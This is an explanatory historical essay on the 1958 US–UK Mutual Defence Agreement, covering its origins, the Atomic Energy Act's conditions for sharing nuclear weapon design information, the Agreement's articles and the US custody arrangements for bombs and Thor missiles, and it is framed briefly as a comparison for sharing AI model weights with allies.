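# The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement: Sharing Nuclear Weapon Design Information with an Ally, and Whether Its Terms Suit AI Model Weights

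## How Britain lost and regained access to American nuclear secrets, 1943–1958

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement is a treaty under which the United States and Britain exchange classified information on nuclear weapon design, along with some of the materials and components used in the weapons. The two governments signed it in Washington on 3 July 1958, have amended it many times, and extended it indefinitely in November 2024. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister who secured it, called it "the Great Prize". The United States has nuclear cooperation agreements with other allies, including France, but none is as broad.

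For almost seventy years, the United States has shared its most dangerous technical secrets with Britain under written terms. The Agreement is therefore a useful comparison for the newer question of whether the United States could share its most capable AI models with close allies. Model weights are a file of learned numbers that suitable computers and software can run as a working AI model. Anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer's help and make more copies of the file.

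The United States refused to share nuclear secrets with Britain for twelve years before the agreement's nuclear terms took shape. The legal basis for the refusal was the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act created a legal category, Restricted Data, for information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear materials. Restricted Data is secret from its creation, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Act also set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran nuclear weapon development and held the design information. Nuclear sharing was overseen by another body the Act created, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, and a president needed its goodwill to tell Britain anything important.

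### Wartime promises

Britain had started its own weapon project, code-named Tube Alloys, early in the Second World War. On 19 August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt merged it with the American Manhattan Project in the secret Quebec Agreement. They did so, according to the preamble in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), because pooling people and resources would bring the bomb sooner and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be wasteful. The two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other. They also agreed that neither would use it against anyone else, or give anyone else information about it, without the other's consent.

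The partners shared more about some subjects than others. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum that Arneson apparently wrote for a summit in December 1953, quotes the rules. Members of the joint Combined Policy Committee and their immediate advisers would exchange everything. Scientists working on the same problem in the two countries would have "full and effective interchange". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve arrangements case by case.

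In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, the two leaders went further and agreed in an aide-mémoire, a short written record of their conversation, that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. The agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successors, and he died the following April. American officials then misplaced their copy in the files, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photograph of the document. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill assured him that a special section of the Air Ministry had taken the photograph and that a trusted officer had flown it out.

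The new leaders, President Harry Truman and Prime Minister Clement Attlee, tried again on 16 November 1945, when they and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They soon found that they meant different things by this. Attlee's government had decided to build reactors to produce plutonium and wanted American help. American officials doubted that such plants should be built in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter required members to register new treaties, which would have meant revealing a private atomic pact during talks on international control.

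Truman told Attlee that "full and effective" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant plant designs. The Quebec text partly supports his reading, since it applied those words to research and not to plants, but the 1945 memorandum had no such limit. Attlee replied that Britain had given up atomic work at home during the war and was entitled to the results. According to Arneson, he also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain.

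The McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made it a crime to pass Restricted Data to any foreign country, including allies, with penalties up to death. While Congress was debating the bill, Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union from inside the wartime project, was arrested. His case partly explains why the final law was so severe.

### Uranium, bombs and spies

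Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, so British stocks grew far beyond current needs while the American programme ran short. By the end of 1947, about 1,900 long tons of ore from the Belgian Congo was stored in Lancashire on the partners' joint account, along with 1,350 more for British use.

After consulting the Joint Committee, the Truman administration reopened negotiations to gain access to the ore. The talks produced a set of agreed minutes, the Modus Vivendi, on 7 January 1948. It replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended any British say in when the United States might use the bomb. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. These included health and safety, radioisotopes and the detection of distant nuclear explosions, but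 not weapon design.

It was a poor bargain for Britain. Arneson reported that the United States consistently obtained most of the available ore and, because of the 1946 Act, shared less information than the British would have liked. The clause on detecting explosions proved to be the valuable one, because it gave British and American intelligence officers a reason to keep working together on Soviet atomic activity, which they did through the spy scandals that followed.

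In 1949 the Americans offered to make bombs in the United States available for British use if Britain cut back its own programme. Britain would have had weapons well before its own target date of late 1952, though most of the components would have stayed in North America. British ministers refused, saying that a first-class power could not depend on others for such weapons, but then proposed limiting their programme in return for American bombs. Lewis Strauss of the AEC and two senators on the Joint Committee, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, opposed a deal.

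On 2 February 1950 British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British wartime team and had given the Soviet Union what he learned there. The proposal was dropped after his arrest. In 1951 Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, defected to Moscow. He had been a British member of the Combined Policy Committee from January 1947 to August 1948, including when it agreed the Modus Vivendi.

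The spy cases strengthened existing American opposition to sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. Truman had his own reasons for withholding plant designs, and Strauss and the senators opposed the 1949 deal before Fuchs's arrest. But each case gave opponents an argument that was hard to answer, because Fuchs and Maclean had gained access to American secrets through the partnership itself.

Britain built a bomb despite America's refusal to share nuclear secrets, which if anything made ministers more determined. Brown (2008), in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that Britain went ahead while short of money partly because it feared the Soviet Union, but also because it "distrusted the USA" and wanted to remain a great power.

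### A partial opening

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Any hope that this would impress Washington ended on 1 November, when the United States tested a true thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion and can be far more powerful. *The British Nuclear Program and the United States* (Barry, 2017) quotes one congressman who dismissed an exchange with Britain as "trading a horse for a rabbit".

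Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, thought the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation". The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear weapon that August, and Eisenhower told Congress that the law was obsolete. In December he met Churchill, who was prime minister again, in Bermuda, and they discussed giving British bombers access to American bombs in wartime. The Act was an obstacle even to this, because an air force needs to know a bomb's weight and dimensions to carry it and how it falls to aim it, and all of this information was Restricted Data.

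The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the rules enough for practical military cooperation. Under an agreement of 15 June 1955, the United States could give Britain atomic information for defence planning and training, including the external characteristics of weapons but not what was inside them. A 1956 agreement on submarine reactors collapsed when members of the Joint Committee challenged its legality and British security standards.

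In *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, Eisenhower heartily agreed with Anthony Eden, Churchill's successor, that the world should see the two countries cooperating on military atomic matters, but warned of sensitive issues in domestic politics. Relations got much worse in late October 1956, when Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal without consulting Washington. Loayza's introduction to an American ambassador's paper on the aftermath describes how Eisenhower pressed them into a ceasefire and how Macmillan, a wartime colleague of Eisenhower's, set about repairing the damage after replacing Eden in January 1957. In March the two men met in Bermuda and discussed American missiles for British bases.

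### Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch badly shook Americans' belief that their technology was ahead and kept them safe. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Strauss, by now chairman of the AEC, visited Macmillan on 9 October. The next day Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower urging the two countries to pool their efforts. Eisenhower replied on 11 October that he had "long been an earnest advocate of closer ties" (*Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*).

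A second British letter, *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, followed within days and proposed a meeting that would produce a joint directive to the two leaders' staffs. Macmillan had considered using a lecture or an honorary degree as a cover story for the trip but decided that nobody would believe it. On 10 October a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, had caught fire, and he played down the accident because he feared Congress would take it as proof of British incompetence.

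The Americans made the important decision before he arrived. On 22 October Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed to announce that they would ask Congress to change the law, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). They were wary of doing it for Britain alone. Dulles said the British wanted to stress their special relationship with the United States, but Washington had to show interest in all its allies, who felt dependent on nuclear weapons but remote from decisions about them. When Eisenhower suggested emphasising that, of the allies, only Britain and the United States produced atomic weapons, Dulles advised against overstressing it.

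Two days later at the White House, the leaders appointed two study groups, one on nuclear cooperation and one on missiles. The Harvard Crimson (1957) reported that they asked for recommendations before the day was over. Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, ran the nuclear group. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, and Sir Richard Powell of the Ministry of Defence ran the missile group. On 25 October Eisenhower and Macmillan initialled a Memorandum of Understanding.

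Britain achieved its own thermonuclear breakthrough afterwards, with the Grapple X test on 8 November 1957. Its first attempts, in May and June that year, had given disappointing yields of about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons.

Historians usually attribute the American reversal to the Soviet shock, Britain's independent success, or, as Barry does, both. Eisenhower and Dulles settled on a new law seventeen days before Grapple X, so the British hydrogen bomb cannot have prompted that decision. Britain's atomic bomb of 1952 had not moved Congress either, and Eisenhower, who disliked the McMahon Act, had won only modest changes to it in 1954. After Sputnik, he gained the support of Carl Durham, the Joint Committee's chairman.

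Sputnik also weakened the security case against sharing secrets with Britain, since a leak through London would matter less if the Soviets already had the secret. Eisenhower used this reasoning with Macmillan on 24 October, according to Dulles's record of their conversation (National Security Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1957). Eisenhower said that about four applications were too secret to pool until the Americans were satisfied that the Soviets knew of them. He thought the Soviets already knew about two, which left about two off limits.

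Fear of the Soviet Union was a reason to help every ally, though, and Eisenhower tried to do so. On 3 December he asked congressional leaders for more freedom to cooperate with all of NATO. Congress gave him much less, limiting weapon design information to nations that had already made substantial progress of their own, a condition that only Britain met among the allies. By the time the House voted, in June 1958, Britain had followed Grapple X with another successful thermonuclear test, so sharing designs with the British would not create a new hydrogen-bomb power. The Soviet shock therefore better explains when the law changed, and the British weapons programme better explains why only Britain benefited. The evidence still has gaps. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957) records the initialling of the October understanding, but the understanding's five pages of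 text are withheld from the published volume.

Individuals also mattered, especially Strauss, who had opposed the 1949 deal but changed his mind partly because of his work with Plowden. When Macmillan returned to Washington in June 1958, he expressed "great appreciation" for Strauss's cooperation, according to Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation*. At the same meeting, Dulles described the Joint Committee's amendments as satisfactory, "though not quite what we had wanted", and said that experts from the two countries should start talking before the bill became law because time was short. Eisenhower signed the bill on 2 July. Dulles and Lord Hood, the British minister in Washington, signed the Agreement the next day.

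## Which countries qualify for weapon design information

The law that Eisenhower signed on 2 July 1958 sets conditions that any ally could in principle meet, and it does not mention Britain. A NATO member could meet most of the conditions easily. The hard one is that the United States may share weapon design information only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

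The conditions are in section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act, which comes directly after the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* provision, at 42 U.S.C. 2164. Different kinds of Restricted Data have different rules:

| Provision | What the United States may share | Substantial progress needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 144a | Civilian reactors, production of nuclear materials, health and safety; no weapon design | No |
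| 144b | Data for defence plans, training, assessing enemies, and aircraft or missiles that carry the weapons | No |
| 144c(1) | Data on the weapons themselves, to improve the ally's own | Yes |
| 144c(2) | Research, development and design of military reactors, such as those in submarines | No |

### Using a weapon and designing one

Section 144b is for allies that might have to fight with American nuclear weapons but do not make their own. The Defense Department may give them Restricted Data to draw up defence plans, train people in using the weapons or defending against them, judge what an enemy's weapons can do, and develop compatible delivery systems. The National Security Council had already argued, in a policy statement printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, that telling allies more would let them plan their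 own defence intelligently and make them readier to act with the United States in a crisis.

The Defense Department may share some design information under 144b if one of the permitted purposes requires it. Before Congress amended the subsection in 1958, it barred sharing anything that would reveal important facts about the design of a weapon's nuclear components. Subsections 144b and 144c(1) therefore now differ more in the purpose of sharing than in the subject matter.

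Section 144c(1) is meant to help an ally make better weapons. The data the ally receives must be "necessary to improve its atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability", so American officials cannot share a design merely as a favour.

Three further conditions apply under both 144b and 144c. The president must determine that the sharing will promote American defence and security and will not be an "unreasonable risk" to them. The ally must belong to an international defence arrangement with the United States, which in practice has meant NATO, and must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence. The two governments must also have an agreement that meets section 123 of the Act.

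When George W. Bush approved an extension of part of the Agreement in 2004, his finding on risk took up one sentence of a memorandum, which the Acronym Institute's *Amendment to the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004) reproduces. In a message to Congress, he said that the two countries had cooperated closely before and that Britain had committed its nuclear forces to NATO. Neither the memorandum nor the message mentions substantial progress. By then nobody doubted that Britain had made it. The Act also requires the president to judge only the risk. The ally must have made substantial progress, but the Act doesn't assign anyone to decide whether it has.

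Section 123 lets Congress block a proposed agreement. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (Udell, 1976) reprints the 1958 version. The agreement must state the terms, duration and scope of the cooperation and include the ally's guarantees on security. The president sends it to Congress, where it must wait for sixty days while Congress is in session. In 1958 the two houses could block it during those sixty days by passing a concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. Congress has since replaced this with a joint resolution, which a president can veto, so blocking an agreement is now harder.

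### The debate in Congress

Strauss sent the administration's proposals to Congress in January 1958. A Joint Committee subcommittee held hearings on twelve days between 29 January and 28 May, according to the dates in the Online Books Page's *More about United States. Congress. Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. The committee then wrote its own bill, and the final law was stricter than the administration's draft.

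Dulles had worried about favouring Britain over other allies, but the bill's critics in Congress feared that the United States would help too many countries. Their leader was Clinton Anderson, a Democratic senator from New Mexico and a member of the Joint Committee. In July 1956, as the committee's chairman, Anderson (1956) had written to Eisenhower to dispute the administration's reading of the 1954 Act on sharing reactor data, though he accepted that officials had negotiated in good faith.

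The bill already required an ally to have made substantial progress before it could receive nuclear material for weapons. Anderson's amendments extended this requirement to the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), he said that without the change, the United States could end up supplying a "do-it-yourself" atomic bomb kit. A country with all the other parts would need only the fissile material to complete a bomb. Congress accepted the amendments.

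The Federation, a group of scientists and engineers concerned with public policy, gave Anderson an argument about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In a statement on 23 June, which Anderson put in the Congressional Record, the Federation warned that the nuclear stalemate would become more precarious as more nations acquired the weapons. But it considered Britain a special case and thought it reasonable to share weapon information with the British alone.

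The Act does not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained the term in *Amendment to Atomic energy act of 1954, as amended*, its report accompanying the Senate bill. An ally had to be able to make a variety of atomic weapons on its own. It also had to have built and operated the necessary facilities, including weapons laboratories, factories and a test site, and trained people to run each of them. Theoretical knowledge of weapon design or a limited number of tests fell considerably short of this standard.

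That standard is demanding, but it appears in a committee report, which does not bind a president as the text of a law does. In the Senate debate, the bill's supporters said that only Britain would qualify for the time being. Other senators replied that without a better definition, a future administration might be lax in deciding which countries qualified. The waiting period helped to settle these doubts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the waiting period won the votes of several legislators who would otherwise have opposed the bill.

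House members were also concerned that most of them would never see the secret details of an agreement they were supposed to review. According to Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, they asked what the Joint Committee would tell them. The committee promised to report to both houses as fully as security allowed. In practice, Congress's review depended heavily on the committee's eighteen members.

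The waiting period also explains why the original Agreement took effect much faster than its first amendment. Congress had cut the wait from sixty days to thirty, but only for agreements submitted to the Eighty-fifth Congress. The Agreement therefore came into force on 4 August 1958, a month after it was signed. The 1959 amendment went to the Eighty-sixth Congress and had to wait the full sixty days.

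The shorter period made a large difference in 1958 because Congress adjourned on 24 August, and under section 123 the count stops whenever either house adjourns for more than three days. A sixty-day count that began in early July would have stopped then and resumed only in January 1959.

### Who approves each exchange

An agreement under section 123 permits cooperation in general, but a separate determination must cover the particular information the United States proposes to share. At first, Eisenhower made these determinations himself. On 19 August 1958, about two weeks after the Agreement took effect, the Defense Department and the AEC asked him to approve the subjects for the first meetings with British weapon scientists (State Department, *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*).

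Officials soon wanted to relieve Eisenhower of the task. By September 1958 the government had drafted an order to delegate the determinations, and the State Department (1958) commented on it at the end of the month. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the AEC, also put forward a draft in *Letter to the President from John A. McCone*. The final version took another year, and in the summer of 1959 Eisenhower was still personally approving items as minor as the release of price information for weapon parts.

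President Eisenhower signed *Executive Order 10841* (National Archives, 1959) on 30 September. Under the order, a president's approval of an agreement also authorises the cooperation it describes. The secretary of defense and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) then decide together whether each proposed exchange would promote American security without unreasonable risk. They consult other agencies as needed, and if they cannot agree, the president decides. The order did not delegate the president's power to approve programmes for transferring weapon parts and nuclear materials. The Department of Energy has since inherited the AEC's role.

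In evidence to a 1961 hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, AEC commissioner John Graham said that the Defense Department sent a recommendation, which the commissioners considered, and that they joined in the determination if they were satisfied (*Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France*, 1961).

President John F. Kennedy had partly reversed the delegation a month before that hearing. His order of 10 August 1961 required the Defense Department and the AEC to send him each determination under 144b, which would take effect after fifteen days unless he disapproved it. He did not change the delegation under 144c. Decisions to give Turkey data for training its pilots therefore had to go to the president, but decisions to give Britain weapon design data did not if the two agencies agreed. For Britain, the main political decision was whether to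 have an agreement at all, and specialist agencies handled most of what followed.

### How the rule worked for different allies

When Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, U.S. law did not allow it to receive American weapon designs, however far its own program had advanced. *Public Law 235* (1951) had allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to share certain Restricted Data with other nations, but not weapon designs.

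Britain would also have failed the 1958 standard if it had been law when Britain had tested only one device. Britain already had a weapons laboratory and made its own plutonium, but the Joint Committee wanted a variety of weapons and more than a few tests. By the summer of 1958 Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs and put atomic bombs into service with the Royal Air Force, so it easily met the standard. The committee almost certainly knew this when it wrote its definition, which closely resembles a description of the British programme.

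Canada did not qualify because it had chosen not to build nuclear weapons. It had cooperated with the United States on atomic matters for as long as any ally except Britain, but 144c(1) makes no exception for friendship or past help. In 1959 Canada got a narrower agreement than Britain's.

Several other NATO members also signed agreements of the 144b type. West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey did so in 1959, and Italy's agreement followed early in 1961. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) considered a similar one with Belgium. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department told the 1961 hearing that the differences between these agreements were very minor and mostly came from translation and negotiation. The French, for example, had asked for a different title.

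France is the hardest case because it already had nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more before its agreement with the United States reached Congress in September 1961. The agreement still gave it only 144b information. French crews could learn how to load an American bomb onto an aircraft, test it after loading and monitor it in flight. When James Van Zandt, a Republican congressman, asked whether the French would learn about "the construction of the bomb and its operation", Johnson said they would not.

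France's few tests probably fell short of the Joint Committee's definition, but the officials at the hearing did not rely on this. They said that American policy was to discourage allies from developing nuclear weapons and that France's bomb had not changed that policy. The progress requirement is therefore only a minimum, and an administration can still refuse to share designs with an ally that meets it on other grounds.

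The other conditions left considerable room for judgment. Johnson cited President Charles de Gaulle's firm support over Berlin as evidence of France's contribution to mutual defence. Van Zandt pointed out that American tactical aircraft had had to leave France and that the French navy had withdrawn from NATO's forces. Neither fact prevented the finding that France was making "substantial and material contributions". Kennedy wanted the agreement in force quickly because of the Berlin crisis, and Congress waived the rest of the sixty days in a law he approved on 4 October.

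France could also receive help with military reactors under separate rules. Neither section 144c(2), which covers information on these reactors, nor the rules for supplying their fuel include a progress test. In 1959 the United States had agreed to supply France with nuclear material for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor.

American officials continued to withhold help with French nuclear weapons through most of the 1960s. By the end of that period, France had a nuclear force in service and had tested a hydrogen bomb, in August 1968. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* attributes the refusal partly to quarrels over how to organise the Western alliance. Some senior officials also feared that French weapons could start an arms race in Western Europe or even trigger a nuclear war. Richard Nixon, who was less firmly opposed to proliferation,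 changed the policy after he became president in 1969.

The help remained secret until 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, described it in an article based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the White House denied that the cooperation had broken the Atomic Energy Act and said that a 1985 amendment to the 1961 agreement allowed exchanges on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities and installations.

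As officials had described it to Congress, the 1961 agreement did not authorize helping the French design weapons. If Nixon's administration gave such help under that agreement, it bypassed the review that had persuaded doubtful legislators to vote for the 1958 law. Senators had worried that a later president might interpret "substantial progress" too generously, but the French case suggests that a president might also not ask Congress at all.

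### Rewarding allies that build their own weapons

An obvious objection to the progress test is that it rewards countries for building nuclear weapons. The United States urged its allies not to build them, then reserved its most valuable information for Britain, which had done so anyway. Canada, which chose not to build them, received less. The American offer of 1949, by contrast, would have rewarded Britain for restraint.

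The test's defenders can reply that it limits the number of countries that know how to make the weapons. Giving designs to a country without a proven weapons industry might create another nuclear power, while giving them to a country that has one can at most improve its arsenal. This was why the Federation of American Scientists could accept sharing with Britain in 1958 while opposing a broader law. But the Federation's *FAS Opposes Atom Data Exchange* (1959) records that its representative testified in July 1959 against a new set of agreements with seven allies, including Britain.

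The 144b agreements also gave allies an incentive not to build nuclear weapons. A country without its own could train its forces to use American ones and take part in planning for a nuclear war. It did not control the weapons, which was not enough for de Gaulle, but it had a larger role than the McMahon Act had allowed.

There is little evidence that any country started a weapons programme in the hope of receiving American designs. Britain decided to build a bomb more than ten years before the 1958 law. France tested its first bomb nineteen months after the law passed, much too soon for the law to have prompted the effort. An ally would also have had to spend years and a great deal of money to qualify, and Washington might still have refused, as it did with France.

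The stronger criticism is that the rule was wasteful. British scientists spent scarce money solving problems that Americans had already solved, and the United States had less influence over the British programme while it was taking shape. Congress accepted these drawbacks because information cannot be taken back. John Pastore, the Joint Committee's vice chairman, pointed out at the 1961 hearing that officials could reconsider from day to day what to give the French, but once they had given it, "it has been released and that is it".

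## Information, components, materials and weapons: what could be handed over

The Agreement lets the United States give Britain weapon designs permanently but forbids it to hand over complete weapons. This is so even though a government can take back a bomb but not information.

Accounts of nuclear sharing often run four things together. Design information is knowledge of how to make a weapon, such as drawings, specifications and test results. Non-nuclear components are the parts of a weapon that contain no fissile material, the material that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Special nuclear material is that material itself, plutonium and enriched uranium. A complete weapon is the assembled device. The Agreement treats each of them differently, and it has separate rules for submarine reactors:

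| Item | Article | Can Britain receive it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for planning, training, intelligence, delivery systems and military reactors | II.A | Yes | Both governments together |
| Weapon design information | II.B | Yes | The supplier, after consulting the recipient |
| Submarine reactor | III | Yes, one plant in the 1958 text | The US government, which authorises a private seller |
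| Non-nuclear components and special nuclear material | III bis | Yes, since 1959 | Both governments agree quantities and terms |
| Complete weapons | V.B | No | Nobody |

### Information

Article II sorts classified information by purpose. Under II.A, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), the governments exchange what they jointly decide is necessary for any of five purposes. Four match those in section 144b of the American law, and the fifth is the design of military reactors.

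Article II.B covers other classified information about weapons, including how to design them. The supplier alone decides, after consulting the recipient, whether the information is necessary to improve the recipient's weapons. This condition closely follows section 144c(1) of the American law. British scientists could explain why they needed an American design, but the United States decided whether to share it. The clause applies to both countries, so Britain decides what its own laboratories tell the Americans.

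A reluctant supplier can refuse under either paragraph, because Article I makes every exchange depend on the supplier's own judgment of the benefits and risks, much as the American law does. The recipient takes information at its own risk, since under Article IV the supplier does not guarantee that a drawing is accurate or complete.

The two governments later widened Article II. An unofficial text of the amended Agreement in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) adds "sensitive nuclear technology" and "controlled nuclear information" to the classified information in the original. It mentions the properties of special nuclear materials and the technology for producing and processing them.

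### Components and materials

The 1958 text allowed Britain to buy reactor equipment and fuel but no weapon parts. Article III bis, signed on 7 May 1959, allowed it to buy those too. The article had an expiry date, which was removed in 2024. The UK Foreign Office's *Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959) narrowly defines non-nuclear parts as those that are specially designed for atomic weapons, are not in general use in other products, and contain no special nuclear material. A switch also sold for use in radios is therefore not a weapon part, even if it is used in a bomb.

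The article also covers other parts of weapons systems that reveal atomic information. The United States may transfer either kind of part only to improve Britain's "state of training and operational readiness". It may transfer nuclear material for British weapons only if it determines, after consulting Britain, that the transfer is necessary to improve British weapon design, development or manufacture. It doesn't have to make that determination for military reactor material.

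Britain may use the material only for the purpose for which it was sent. This limit would be hard to enforce once British and American plutonium had been mixed, since nobody could tell them apart. The article therefore lets Britain use mixed material for something else if it keeps an equivalent amount of its own material for the original purpose. The same rule applies to material that Britain sends to the United States.

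On the day of the signing, Macmillan told Parliament that Britain could now buy component parts of atomic weapons "other than the actual warheads", according to Hansard (1959). Britain could not buy finished warheads, but many of the parts it could buy go inside one. The trade continues. Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024) reported that the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, had counted 955 non-nuclear weapon parts sent to Britain from 2020 to 2023.

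Together, Articles II.B and III bis allow the United States to supply the design, the non-nuclear parts and the fissile material for the same weapon. This comes close to the "do-it-yourself" bomb kit that Senator Anderson warned about, although he wanted to keep it from countries that could not already make the weapons. Article III bis has no clause for parts made of fissile material, so Britain needed factories to make those parts from plutonium and uranium and to assemble the weapons.

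Under Article V.B, "there will be no transfer by either Party of atomic weapons". The definition of an atomic weapon includes prototypes and test devices but excludes a missile or aircraft that can be separated from the device it carries. The United States could therefore sell Britain a missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead without breaching V.B, as long as it kept the warhead.

### The submarine reactor

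Article III is unusual because it relies on a private seller. The United States promised to authorise "a person", which the Agreement defines to include corporations, to sell Britain one complete submarine propulsion plant. Westinghouse, which built reactors for the US Navy, sold the plant and licensed the technology to Rolls-Royce, which acted for the British government. The reactor powered HMS Dreadnought, Britain's first nuclear submarine.

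The failed 1956 agreement on submarine reactors (UK Foreign Office, 1956) provided for exchanges of information. Article X of the new Agreement took over this cooperation, and Article III added the transfer of hardware.

The US government set the terms of the sale and authorised the company to supply the plant, its spare parts and the classified information needed to design, manufacture and operate it. For ten years, American companies could also supply replacement reactor cores. The government itself sold the enriched uranium, at the price the AEC charged American customers.

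Britain thus bought one plant and the knowledge to build more. Limiting the sale to one plant and a ten-year supply of cores makes sense if both governments expected British industry to take over production.

Private ownership complicated patents and liability. Each government gave the other a free licence to any patents it owned in the plant, but neither could license patents that belonged to a company. Article IX made Britain responsible for any claim that the plant infringed someone else's patent. Britain also agreed to cover the US government, though not the seller, against liability for accidents after the equipment left the United States.

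The 2024 amendment replaced Britain's promise to cover American liability with a mutual waiver of claims, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*. The amendment also made the propulsion provisions reciprocal, so that Britain can supply the United States. The International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024) reports that Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, told a House of Lords committee that there was no current plan to do so. The new article covers naval vessels generally and allows transfers to persons whom the recipient government designates, so private companies can receive them too.

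### American bombs on British aircraft

Custody means physically holding and guarding an item. A bank's guards have custody of the money in the vault, but do not own it and may not spend it. One government can own and guard a nuclear weapon while another country's aircraft stands ready to carry it. Custody is also separate from knowing how the weapon works and from having the authority to order its use.

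Project E, which supplied American bombs for the Royal Air Force, depended on these distinctions. Britain had fourteen atomic bombs in 1956 and was building bombers faster than it could arm them. In March 1957 Eisenhower wrote to Macmillan that the United States would store weapons on RAF airfields in American custody, and that the president would decide whether to release them in an emergency. The two sides settled the details in a memorandum of understanding that May.

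American personnel stored and maintained the bombs and kept them ready. British staff could not enter the storage areas, so the RAF could not keep its own bombs there. British crews learned how to carry and drop the American bombs, but not how to make them. The bombs' outside measurements also mattered, because the gap between the bomb-bay doors on Canberra aircraft varied so much that some bombs would not have fitted. Engineers cut half an inch off each tail fin.

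The United States at first supplied the heavier V-bombers with 72 bombs with yields of up to 100 kilotons. It later replaced them with megaton weapons, and the British Treasury immediately asked whether Britain could cancel its own megaton bomb.

The RAF had good reasons to say no. Handing over the American bombs added ten minutes to the bombers' reaction time. The bombs and their guards also had to stay where they were, so the RAF could not scatter its armed aircraft to other airfields to protect them from attack. Duncan Sandys, the minister of defence, and Sir Dermot Boyle, the chief of the Air Staff, argued that Britain needed to be able to start a nuclear war on its own, which it could not do with the half of the force that depended on American permission. In July 1960 the Air Council decided to phase out the American weapons in the strategic bomber force, though other British units kept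 American warheads under similar arrangements until 1992.

Project E was separate from the Mutual Defence Agreement, although some accounts place it under the Agreement. Its memorandum came more than a year earlier, and Article V.B would have prohibited using the Agreement to give the RAF a bomb. The confusion is understandable because Article X brought cooperation under the 1955 information agreement into the new one. From August 1958, information that helped the RAF to carry American bombs could therefore pass under Article II.A, while the bombs themselves remained under the separate arrangement.

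American custody suited bombers that had some warning before taking off, but it was much less practical for air defence. In 1959 American officials considered supplying British fighters with the Genie, a rocket with an atomic warhead for destroying incoming bombers. In a declassified letter from that June, the US Department of Defense warned that the RAF might have to fire such weapons before the president could authorise their transfer. It proposed "control without physical custody", in which the president would give permission in advance and the United States would keep ownership. The RAF never acquired the Genie, but the proposal shows that officials were willing to separate ownership from possession when weapons might be needed within minutes.

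### Thor

The Thor was an American missile that could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. The RAF operated sixty of them from 1959 to 1963. Britain and the United States agreed the terms of supply in an exchange of notes that was signed and took effect on 22 February 1958, according to the UK Parliament's *Exchange of Notes concerning the Supply of Intermediate Range Ballistic Missiles* (1958). This was more than four months before the Agreement.

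The notes (UK Foreign Office, 1958) kept the warheads in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Two days later, Sandys told Parliament that the RAF would man and operate the missiles but not have custody of the warheads, and that Britain was not planning a warhead of its own for them (Hansard, 1958). The two governments had to decide jointly on any launch, and an American officer at each missile held one of the two keys needed to launch it.

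Under this kind of dual control, Britain and the United States both had to agree to a launch, but only the United States owned the warheads.

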